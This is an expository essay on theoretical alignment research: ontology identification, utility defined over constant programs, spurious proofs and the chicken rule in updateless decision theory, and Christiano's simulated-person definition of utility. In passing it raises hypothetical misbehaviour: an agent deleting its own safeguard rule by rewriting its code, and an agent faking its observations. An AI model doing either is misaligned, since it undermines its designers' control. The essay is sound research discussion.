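To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a map in the other direction. He writes this as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. We can take a state of the new model, translate it with φ, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold if we start from the old model, and translated states should also give the right observations. De Blanc therefore looks for the two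 maps that minimise

Σ over x of [D(T₁ˣ, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁, A₀φ) + D(A₀, A₁φ⁻¹)

(His printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, but his text describes this version.)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly an approximate distribution q fits a true distribution p. It equals Σ p × log(p/q) for a single pair of distributions, and de Blanc adds up the values for all the columns. It is zero for a perfect match and infinite if q gives zero probability to something that can happen. When the true outcome is certain, D is −log of the probability that q gives it. With natural logarithms, D is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

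De Blanc wants the map φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models differ only in their labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart. He expects successive models to have similar structures because they describe the same reality.

### The long corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, but stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

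De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The table shows the best φ from ten runs, with the new utilities for de Blanc's goal and for another goal that assigns utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four old squares.

| New square | Old square it translates to | Utility for de Blanc's goal | Utility for the 0, 1, 2, 3 goal |
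|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, which is the answer he thought most plausible. He also thought the agent might stop one square short, because the corridor is longer than it expected. The observation terms rule this out because the agent cannot see the right end wall from new square 4, so translating that square as the old right end would give an infinite penalty.

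The middle square has no clear counterpart, and the method splits it almost evenly between two old squares. This does not affect an agent that cares only about the right end, but it distorts the other goal. In the old corridor, an agent with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 was indifferent between square 2 for certain and a coin toss between squares 1 and 3. After the translation, square 2 has a utility of 1 and the coin toss has an expected utility of only 0.75. Utilities of 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 would have kept the steps equal.

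De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old squares, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, but not for the new middle square, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to end up as either of its neighbours (0.360 and 0.355). Predictions routed through the old model are also less accurate. If the agent moves right from new square 2, it reaches new square 3, but the routed prediction gives that square a probability of only 0.283 (a log loss of 1.26 nats) and gives new square 4 a probability of 0.715.

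De Blanc says the method is ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths and replacement sensors. The local optima are also a concern, because an agent's values could depend on where its search started. Another weakness is that the method ignores the utility function when choosing φ, so it penalizes a mistake about a very important state no more than the same mistake about a state that doesn't matter. With carbon-14, the method would settle a question of value by how closely the atom behaves like the old model's carbon.

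### Ontology identification as a research problem

The Singularity Institute, which published de Blanc's paper, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), states the problem generally. Given goals specified in one ontology and a model of the world, how can one identify the goals' ontology in the model, and which kinds of model make this possible?

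Soares and Fallenstein come to this problem by asking what it means for an agent to perform well in reality. They argue for scoring the history of the environment rather than the agent's observations, because the agent could fake those. In Hutter's framework, that history is the run of some Turing machine, but the goal refers to atoms. Finding atoms inside a machine that runs an atomic model of physics is hard, and a machine that models quantum physics has no basic atoms to find. They cite de Blanc for the view that an agent needs an explicit mechanism for handling such changes in its model of the world, but do not propose one.

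Arbital suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses in a language that represents objects and causes explicitly, such as networks of cause and effect. A program could then search the model for things that fit a description of diamond, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, and repeat the search whenever the model changes. The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but if it defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may be unable to find them once its model describes the universe as quantum fields.

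One commenter on the Arbital page objected that the difficulty comes entirely from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model, which everyone agrees would fail for human values. An agent that learned from its perceptions what "programmer" refers to could use the same learning process after its model of physics changed. This is a good reason not to define utility functions over hand-made models, but the agent's goal would then depend on how the learning process extends a word to cases outside its training.

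### Utility without basic physical states

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski objects to the idea that utility needs a complete physical description as its input. He calls this view "reductive utility". It treats a world as an arrangement of basic stuff, such as quarks, and utility as a computable function of that arrangement. If people value beauty, the function has to include a detector that identifies beauty from the arrangement of quarks.

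Demski prefers a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to events, such as there being a diamond in the drawer. Complete descriptions of the world need not exist, since there may always be more detail to add to any event. Tables and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from experience. The main requirement is that utilities average correctly. If an event E divides into two mutually exclusive events A and B, then

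U(E) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

An agent that learns about isotopes can keep the utility it already assigns to a diamond. Suppose that utility is 10, and the agent thinks a diamond has a 0.9 chance of being pure carbon-12 and a 0.1 chance of containing some carbon-14. It could value both kinds at 10, or value them at 11 and 1, since 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. The framework keeps the agent consistent but doesn't determine how it should value the new cases. A review posted below *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* says the proposal is at best a hint of a solution until someone specifies the language of the events and how observations change their utilities.

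Demski also wants to allow utility functions that no program can compute. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that checks the history day by day would run forever on a history with no press. But the agent needs only the probability that it will eventually press the button. Suppose that probability starts at ½, and the chance of a press on the first day is ¼. If the first day passes without a press, the probability of an eventual press drops to ⅓, and expected utility falls from 0 to about −3.3. The reviewer replied that this works only for convenient probabilities. If the press comes on the day a randomly chosen program halts, simulating each day is easy, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the press ever comes.

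Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, agrees that utility should not depend on microscopic physics but would keep the utility function. In a reply to Demski, Kosoy argued that the function can take as input a description of the world in its author's own terms. Microscopic physics then gives a more detailed account of how the world, described in those terms, changes over time. If the goal concerns temperature, the agent considers only hypotheses that include temperature, whether they explain it by atoms or by quantum fields. Each hypothesis includes its own link to the coarse description, so the agent never has to translate its utility function. This works best when new physics explains the old description. If the old description was wrong, as with the four-square corridor, its author must have made it general enough to allow for the truth.

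Demski doubted that any one coarse description could capture how people switch between different ways of talking about what matters. He also worried that an agent with no probabilities for the microscopic details would avoid every unusual experiment in case it destroyed the world. Kosoy answered that the agent would not be so uncertain, because it would have a prior over specific refinements of the coarse description. Kosoy added that a machine should learn how people's preferences shift as a fact about people, rather than derive it from a theory of rationality. Kosoy later proposed defining utility over computations.

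### Newer results on translating concepts

De Blanc's search always returns some map, even when no good translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept in one model must be a function of the concepts in another. They assume that both models make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, and that each model's hidden variables fully explain the correlation between the parts. A hidden variable of the old model then translates into every such new model exactly when each part alone determines it.

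The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting this condition. Measuring either of two well-separated regions gives the temperature, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the other. Any variables that explain why the regions are correlated must therefore contain the temperature. The condition is also necessary, because another model could use the complete state of one region as its hidden variable, and the temperature would then have to be determined by that region alone. De Blanc's temperature goal could carry over to quantum physics in this way, with a nearly deterministic φ.

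The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the record, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the record.

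But many concepts do not meet the conditions, and the two models must also agree about the relevant observations. De Blanc's two corridor models disagree, because an agent walking from the left end expects to see the right end after three steps in the old model and four in the new one. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends this kind of result from a single variable to whole hierarchies of concepts, as *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* explains, but it too is about matching concepts, not about what an agent should value.

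*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) comes closer to translating values. Lang and Forré represent a person's evaluation of an AI system's behaviour as a weighted sum of features. If a linear map turns the machine's features into the person's, the person's weights determine the weights on the machine's features. For example, if a person gives each diamond a weight of 5 and the machine counts small and large diamonds separately, both counts receive a weight of 5. Lang and Forré prove that a machine can recover the person's evaluations from feedback even when the person's features are unknown, provided its model can represent both the evaluations and the feedback, and the feedback leaves no ambiguity.

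Their example is a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, which gives 16 possible arrangements. The person treats rotations and reflections as equivalent, so they distinguish only three. A machine that assumes the same symmetry can work out the evaluations exactly, but without that assumption several sets of evaluations fit the feedback equally well. The method improves on de Blanc's by showing when the answer is unique, but it infers values from feedback and does not translate an existing utility function.

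Sometimes an old concept has more than one reasonable successor. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, who studies how concepts extend to new situations, gives temperature as an example. The everyday idea could become either the physicist's quantity, defined by how energy changes with entropy, or the sensation of heat. He suggests that an agent could hedge between such candidates, for example by adding the logarithms of their utilities. Suppose one plan scores 100 by one candidate and 1 by the other, while a second plan scores 50 by both. Adding the scores favours the first plan by 101 to 100, but adding their natural logarithms favours the second by 7.8 to 4.6.

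Hedging fails when the candidates are direct opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of a person who wants a high bank balance. One candidate reverses that preference once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, after which no balance is good by both candidates. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hints at them, just as scientists ignore the hypothesis that a well-tested regularity will reverse on an arbitrary date.

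## Maximising a number that is already fixed by its definition

If a constant program, which takes no input, defines a machine's utility, nothing in the definition needs translating when the machine's model of the world changes. But the program's code already fixes the utility (in Christiano's definition, what a simulated person would decide), so it is unclear what maximising that number could mean.

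Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov proposed an answer in 2010. They built on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent compares actions by working out what would logically follow if its program produced each one. If the program that defines the utility contains the agent's program, or another program that always gives the same output as the agent's, then the agent's reasoning is part of the calculation that produces the number. The number's value therefore depends on what the agent decides, even though the agent never changes it.

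### Newcomb's problem as a program

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both that box and a clear box containing 1,000. A predictor who is always right has already filled the opaque box. It contains 1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the clear box, and nothing otherwise. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, discusses a program that Slepnev had written for this problem. In slightly rearranged form it reads:

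```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    clear = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + clear
```

The agent's program returns 1 to take the opaque box alone and 2 to take both. The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the choice. If agent() returns 1, world() returns 1,000,000, and if agent() returns 2, world() returns 1,000.

It is tempting to treat the two calls as a hidden input. But we can replace each call with the agent's own code, which takes no input either, and that leaves one long calculation in which nothing is marked as the agent's choice. Nesov uses another version of the program to show why this matters:

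```
def world2():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    clear = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + clear
```

The predictor now runs agent2(), which always gives the same output as agent(), though its code may look nothing like agent()'s. Someone who searches world2() for the agent's choice will find only the call that decides whether to take the clear box. If they vary that call's output and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always looks better by 1,000. An agent that reasons this way takes both boxes and receives 1,000.

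Nesov also considers a program world3(action), in which the choice is an explicit input and agent2() still makes the prediction. The problem is the same as before, but the notation makes it easy to assume that the action matters only through the input, a mistake Nesov calls "explicit dependence bias". The remedy is to insert agent() as the input, which makes the program constant again, and then to work out from scratch how its output depends on the agent.

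One commenter asked why the agent should not simply replace the calls to itself with each possible action, run the program each time and pick the best result. This works for world() but fails for world2(), because the agent would leave agent2() unchanged. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* describes the same failure in terms of causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. A causal agent treats any calculation that it cannot finish as an unknown that does not depend on its choice. If agent2() returns 1 with probability p, then taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the agent takes both for every value of p. An agent that can prove that agent() and agent2() have the same output compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 instead. (In world(), where both calls are to the same function, even the causal agent takes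 one box.)

### Choosing an action by proof

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, gives a procedure for an agent that has the source code of both programs. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of this form:

if agent() = a, then world() = u

When the search ends, the agent returns the action a from the statement with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem both proofs are easy, and neither requires knowing how agent() works. Assuming agent() = 1, the opaque box adds 1,000,000 and the clear box adds nothing. Assuming agent() = 2, the opaque box adds nothing and the clear box adds 1,000. The agent compares the two values and returns 1. For world2(), the agent must also prove that agent2() = agent().

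The output of world() was therefore always 1,000,000. Nesov points out that the decision still matters, because an agent usually cannot infer its environment's output in advance. It usually cannot infer its own decision in advance either, but it can make the statement "agent() = 1" true by returning 1, and the value of world() then follows. An agent can control a fixed value in this way only if the value depends on what the agent returns. The number of primes below 2^(2^100) is also the output of a constant program, but no agent can control it because it does not depend on what the agent returns.

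The procedure seems like it should fail. In logic, an "if … then" statement with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. The agent returns 1, so "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5,000,000" is true. If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take both boxes.

Slepnev replies that the agent cannot find such a proof unless its axioms are faulty. Suppose it did, and 5,000,000 was the highest value it found. It would then return 2, which would make the premise true, so world() would have to return 5,000,000. But world() would return 1,000, so the agent would have proved something false. If the proof system is sound (it proves only true statements), the statement on which the agent acts must always be correct. The agent can consider actions it will not take because it has not yet proved that it will not take them.

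### Spurious proofs

Slepnev's argument rules out values that are too high for the chosen action, but not values that are too low for the others. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes an agent that finds proofs of "if agent() = 1, then world() = 0" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000". The agent returns 2, so the first statement is true because its premise is false. The agent has lost 999,000 without proving anything false. It acts on the highest value it finds, so it would have been safe if it had searched long enough to also find the proof that taking one box yields 1,000,000.

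In a simpler example, the 5-and-10 problem, an agent chooses between 5 and 10. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how the agent could prove that it takes the 5. If such a proof exists, there is also a proof that the agent does not take the 10. Anything follows from a false premise, so there is then a proof that taking the 10 would yield 0. If the agent's search reaches that proof before the proof that taking the 10 yields 10, the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. So, with this search order, if "the agent takes the 5" is provable, it is true.

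The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning if it contains enough information about the order of the search. By Löb's theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers) proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. The agent's system therefore proves that the agent takes the 5, and the agent does so. Benson-Tilsen notes that the argument cannot work for every search order, because if it did, it would also prove that the agent takes the 10.

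*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that is given a proof by a separate program. The agent receives 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. It checks any proof it is given and, if the proof is valid, takes the action the proof shows to be best. The program searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that every other action yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent takes action 1. The claim about the other actions is then true because its premise, that the agent takes one of them, is false. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, so the agent follows a valid proof and gets 5 instead of 10.

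This can also happen by accident. If the program that defines the utility performs a long calculation before returning 10, the genuine proof has to include the steps of that calculation, which the spurious proof can omit. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one first. An agent can therefore choose badly even if it uses only valid proofs.

### Taking any action that the agent can prove it will not take

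Slepnev and Nesov's solution is a rule that they call playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives the agent access to an imaginary device that can determine whether any given statement has a proof. The agent then follows these steps:

1. If there is a proof that the agent will not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a value u and a proof that taking a yields u. If some action has no such proof, give up.
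3. Take the action with the highest value.

Suppose the system proved that taking one box yields 0. It can also prove from the code of world() that taking one box yields 1,000,000. Both cannot hold if the agent takes one box, so the system would prove that the agent does not take one box. The first step would then make the agent take one box, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore never proves that taking one box yields 0. The agent finds only the values 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, so it takes one box. In practice the first step never determines the agent's action, but its presence in the code prevents the agent from proving what it will decide.

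A version without the device must limit the search. Nesov shows that if the genuine proofs have length at most L, a spurious proof of similar length would yield a proof, slightly longer than 2L, that the agent does not take the action. The agent can therefore apply the rule to all proofs up to that length before it chooses. The designer must know L in advance, and a commenter pointed out that L could grow with the limit, since the limit is part of the agent's code.

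*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) describes an agent that doesn't need the rule. The agent searches for proofs that an action yields at least u, where u is a rational number. When time runs out, it takes the action with the highest proved minimum. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search finds that taking one box yields at least 1,000,000. A spurious proof of a low minimum does no harm, because the agent goes on to prove higher minimums. The method also handles utilities that are arbitrary real numbers, which no general procedure can compare exactly. But nothing in the program indicates how long the search needs to be.

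Benson-Tilsen proves that playing chicken is the only strategy that guarantees the best result for agents that know their own search order. These agents go through a list of possible utilities for each action in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. The recorded value is always either the true utility or the first value on the list. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that tests 0 first for the 10 and 5 first for the 5 will take the 5. If it tests 10 first for both actions, it will take the 10. To be safe in every problem, the agent must start each list with a value at least as high as the utility of any possible outcome. If it could then prove that it would not take an action, it would record that high value for the action, which has the same effect as playing chicken.

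Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory. The agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself, and it may delete the rule if it can rewrite its own code. The rule also doesn't protect reasoning about other agents. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* shows this by applying a similar procedure to a program that always chooses Low, when High yields 3, Med 2 and Low 1. The procedure can prove that the program does not choose Med, and therefore that choosing Med would yield 3. If it considers Med before High, it names Med as the program's best option.

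Several people hoped to identify spurious statements by the length of their proofs. One suggestion was to reject "if P, then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat such a test by changing the proof system to lengthen certain proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that this yields 10. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, action 1 ought to yield 10.

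But Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 0. If the agent takes action 1, there must be a proof that action 1 yields 10. Peano arithmetic can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, that the utility is 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it could prove its own consistency only if it were inconsistent, in which case action 1 would yield 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and receives 5. The proof is short and does not begin by disproving its premise, yet few people would accept it as an account of what would have happened if the agent had taken action 1.

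### Preference as a definition of the actual utility

In the 2010 discussion, Nesov announced a further step, in which the world program would be replaced by a "preference" that need not be a program. An agent that reasons by proof never runs the world program. It only proves statements about the program's output, so any precise definition of that output will work, even one that no computer can evaluate.

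Nesov's general version starts from a standard mathematical theory, such as set theory, and adds two symbols, A for the action the agent actually takes and U for the utility that actually results. The axioms for A describe the agent, and the axioms for U are its preference. The axioms for A need not mention U, or the reverse. The agent's task is to connect the two symbols by proving statements of the form "if A = x, then U = y".

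Ordinary utility functions and possible worlds then follow from the two definitions. A utility function here is a function F from actions to utilities for which the agent can prove that F(A) = U and can prove a definite value of F(x) for every possible action x. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. The second condition excludes a function that returns U for every action, which would meet the first condition but be useless. There is only one such F for a given set of actions, because if two candidates gave different values for some action, the agent could prove that it does not take that action, which the chicken rule prevents.

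Standard decision theory begins with a set of possible worlds and a utility for each, whereas Nesov begins with one definition of the actual utility. The possible worlds are then the outcomes that appear in the statements the agent proves. The designer does not have to specify what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, or how good that would be, but both must be implicit in the definition of U.

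*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) applies this to the probability of a particular string of bits under the universal prior, a number that no program can compute. The proposal is meant for a designer who does not know the true laws of physics and so cannot say how to find people or paperclips in a model of the world. The designer encodes the shape of a paperclip as a string and tells the agent to make that string as probable as possible. The universal prior depends on the outputs of all programs, including those that compute our world with the agent in it. If the agent filled the world with paperclips, those programs would produce the string more often.

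The post warns against building such a machine, because a well-meaning designer might use a string that describes happiness and lose most other human values. A commenter also doubted that the string would refer to the intended things, because a physical description of a memory chip containing a string looks nothing like the string. Another participant replied that a short program converts one into the other, but the first commenter expected that finding and reading the memory could take more information than describing the universe and the string together. The agent no longer needs a list of the objects in its world, but the question of how a formula refers to real things remains.

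### Objections to constant programs as goals

A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post objected that an agent with limited resources may be able to prove different things about different programs that return the same number, so its behaviour would depend on how someone happened to write the program. Nesov accepted this and replied that only the definition matters, not the number it defines. If the agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box, world() has the same output as a program that just returns 1,000,000. But an agent whose utility is the output of the second program has no reason to prefer one box, because every action yields 1,000,000.

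How much this matters depends on what the agent can prove. Slepnev notes that the agent with the imaginary device would recognise any rewritten program that its axioms prove equivalent to the original, and would act as before. The simple program is not one of these, because proving it equivalent to world() would require proving that the agent takes one box, which the chicken rule prevents. A real agent could not always find proofs of equivalence, so it might act differently under two definitions that a mathematician would treat as interchangeable.

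Some constant programs don't look like decision problems. One participant in the discussions gave the example of a program that pays a dollar if the agent's source code, read as a number, is prime. Nesov answered that the payment is the same for every action, so the agent can correctly conclude that its choice makes no difference. Programs that inspect how the agent reasons are harder to deal with. Slepnev conceded that no agent can do well in every world, since a world could be set up to penalise a particular agent's code. He suggested a class of "fair" problems, including Newcomb's problem, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does. But the real world contains the agent's hardware and people who can study it, so a designer cannot assume that every problem will be fair.

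Greater reasoning power can even hurt an agent. Nesov discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn its decision, and taking both boxes then looks better whatever that decision was. The predictor can anticipate this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. Nesov suggests that the agent should take both boxes if it proves, early in its search, that the predictor expects it to take one. This rule would stop the agent from learning the prediction outright, but the agent might still prove that if it takes one box, the predictor expects it to do so. Nesov lists proving that this works as an open problem.

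The most serious practical difficulty is that the proofs may be too long to find. Slepnev agreed that the procedure is "completely impractical" and suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from other sources, such as books on game theory. Nesov proposed letting the agent rely on unproved assumptions and give less weight to longer ones. Slepnev pointed out that a very short assumption, "false", implies everything, so the agent could assign any value to any action.

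The natural alternative is to replace proofs with probabilities, so that the agent estimates the utility assuming it takes each action. Spurious values can reappear. A commenter described a world that returns 1,000 if agent() = 1 and 5 otherwise. If the agent is 99% confident that action 1 yields 1 and that action 2 yields 5, it will take action 2, and both statements will be true. Checking the agent's confidence against the facts would therefore not reveal the mistake.

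An agent that knows its own code well may also give some of its actions a probability of 0, and the usual formula for conditional probability then divides by 0. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could immediately take any such action, as in the chicken rule, but that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements this might make the action's probability only infinitesimally greater than 0. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related criticism of functional decision theory, a later theory by Yudkowsky and Soares. The theory requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than its actual output, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate probabilities under that supposition, which they acknowledge is the theory's main open question. Schwarz also questions why they use a mathematical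 falsehood to represent an action that the agent does not take.

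## Christiano's definition: what a simulated person would decide

In April 2012, Christiano proposed a constant program whose output should be high only if an AI system does what people would want on reflection. The program simulates one person who has an unlimited computer and as much time as they need, and outputs the number this person eventually settles on. The AI tries to make this number as large as possible. No physical computer could finish the calculation, so the AI has to reason about what the person would decide and how that decision depends on the AI's actions.

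Christiano proposed the definition partly because people may have to control powerful AI before they have worked out what they value, and a simulated person could do the philosophy without a deadline. He judged the definition inadequate as a solution to controlling AI and told readers that they would not want to run an AI with these values. But he thought a precise definition would let critics make precise objections, and they soon made many.

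### The person, the computer and the number

The definition starts with H, a mathematical model of one person's brain that specifies how the person would respond to any series of inputs. Christiano picks out H by a brute-force search for a simple program that fits brain-imaging data, so nobody has to understand how the brain works.

T is an idealised computer that H can use. It has unlimited memory, and H receives the result of a calculation without waiting, however long the calculation takes. One commenter worried that such a computer might alter the person to make something easier to explain, in which case specifying a safe one would be almost as hard as the original problem. Christiano replied that T is not an intelligent assistant, and that the standard definition of a Turing machine, or a specification of Python with unlimited memory, would be enough to define it. T only runs the programs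 that the person types, although the person could still type a dangerous one.

H and T then take turns. In simplified form, the whole definition looks like this:

```
def U():
    session = [instructions]
    while True:
        message = H(session)
        if is_final(message):
            return number_in(message)
        session = session + [message, T(message)]
```

H reads the session so far and types a message. If the message is a program, T runs it and adds the result to the session. If the message is a final answer, the process ends and U is the number in that answer, which we can assume is between 0 and 1. The definition includes the code for H, T and the instructions, so U has no inputs.

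The definition leaves the simulated person to work out what worlds are and how actions affect them, using any theory they like to arrive at the number. In later discussions, Christiano had the person output a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of the AI's possible actions. This also avoids deciding in advance what a world is.

Christiano expected the person to begin by creating a pleasant environment and a community of colleagues, who could be copies of the person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. This community could study ethics and decision theory for as long as it wanted before anyone typed a final answer.

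### Programs that never finish

If the person types a program that runs forever, T never replies and U is undefined. Christiano wanted to make this as unlikely as possible because it would be catastrophic, but he thought a complete safeguard was impossible. A commenter objected that when a program hangs on an ordinary computer, the user closes it. Christiano answered that users close programs that take more than a few seconds, whether or not they would eventually have finished. T could similarly stop any program after a million years, but the person will eventually want to run calculations with no fixed limit.

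No perfect safeguard exists. Suppose T had a command that could determine whether any program on T would finish. The person could write a program that applies the command to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "it finishes" and stops if the answer is "it runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

A commenter suggested keeping the time limit but giving T a command that determines whether a program ever finishes, with each use counting as one step. (The contradiction does not arise if the command works only on programs that do not use it.) The person could then settle many questions that would otherwise take an endless search. For example, they could find out whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes by asking whether a search for an exception ever finishes. The commenter acknowledged that the command would make U harder for the AI to reason about, but thought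 it would add little to the existing difficulty.

### Acting on the number without computing it

Christiano argued that an AI could have well-founded beliefs about U even though it could not grasp U's exact form. People can already predict that the simulated person would condemn torture. If the AI can carry out any reasoning that people can, it will make the same prediction and avoid torturing anyone.

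Suppose an AI must decide whether to drain a marsh to build houses. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the simulated person would favour the houses and a 0.4 probability that they would favour the wildlife. It could first study what people value. We assume that the study would reveal the simulated person's verdict and that the delay would lower utility by 0.02.

| Action | U if the person favours houses | U if the person favours wildlife | Expected U |
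|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the marsh | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Leave the marsh | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| Study first, then choose | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The AI should do the study first. Real people are its best source of evidence, because the program that defines U models one of them. Christiano hoped that the AI would realise it could watch people or ask them questions to learn how the definition behaves. The AI would only need to understand roughly what the definition does, as a human reader of the essay can.

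The table assumes that U depends on what the AI does, so the calculation must include the AI's program or an equivalent. The simulated person has to supply this, because the code above does not mention the AI.

### Why the simulated people need a model of the AI

If the person typed 0.7 without considering the AI, the AI would have no reason to prefer one action over another. To give it a reason, the person can use T to simulate many Earth-like worlds that contain the AI, rate what happens in each, and output a weighted average of the ratings. If the AI decides to drain the marsh, its copies in the simulated worlds make the same decision, and the person rates worlds with drained marshes. The AI affects U the same way the agent in Newcomb's problem affects the contents of the opaque box.

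The simulated people can also reward the AI for more than its effects on the world. Christiano pointed out that they could watch the AI reasoning about them before deciding on a number. They might give a high number only if the AI replaced itself with a different kind of agent that they had designed. U would then only have to motivate the AI to build an agent that pursued human values, and would not have to measure those values itself.

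One commenter compared the arrangement to a trade. The AI, which cares only about the output of a calculation, improves the real world for the simulated people, who care about it but cannot act in it. In return, they output a high number. In earlier proposals for such bargains, people could expect only a small share of a universe controlled by an AI with other goals. Here they might get nearly all of it, because the designer chooses an AI that wants something only the simulated people can provide, and they lose nothing by providing it. But the trade works only if each side can predict the other, and the AI has far less computing power for this than the people have with T.

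### Hiding the brain data behind a hash

A commenter on the 2012 proposal challenged the claim that the AI can carry out any reasoning that people can. The challenge uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data into a kind of fingerprint that is easy to compute, but from which it is infeasible to recover the data. In the commenter's scenario, the designer gives the AI only a fingerprint of the brain-imaging data, long enough that no other data will match it. The definition of H now begins with a brute-force search for the data that produce this fingerprint, and continues as before.

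The search would find the original data, so H and U are the same as before. Anyone who knows where the fingerprint came from can still conclude that torture is probably bad according to U. But the AI cannot reach this conclusion from the definition alone unless it can break the hash. So two definitions of the same number can differ enormously in how useful they are as goals.

Under the original definition, the AI has access to the data but may be unable to use them. The commenter thought it implausible that an AI could derive a usable model of a person from brain images if it started with computing power within a couple of orders of magnitude of what an ordinary brain emulation needs. Christiano's essay had suggested that an AI without such a model could use people's models of one another, or ask people questions. The commenter could not see what the AI would ask, or how anyone would answer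 when nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

An AI that knows its own history can use it, along with the definition, to learn about H. If it learns that engineers scanned a woman's brain, computed the fingerprint and wrote the definition, it can infer that H behaves like her, and then study her. This works even with the hash. But the AI must treat facts about the physical world as evidence about the output of an abstract calculation, and Christiano was unsure whether an agent built on updateless decision theory would do so. He suggested that the AI might have to assume that its environment is a random draw from the universal prior, and it was unclear whether an AI with such a complicated U would assume this. An AI that did might conclude that it was living in a simulation run by someone with perverse motives, and behave very differently. He expected a properly formulated version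 of the theory to avoid both problems.

Someone suggested letting the simulated person choose the right prior. Another participant agreed but said the AI would first need workable principles that could be fundamentally corrected later.

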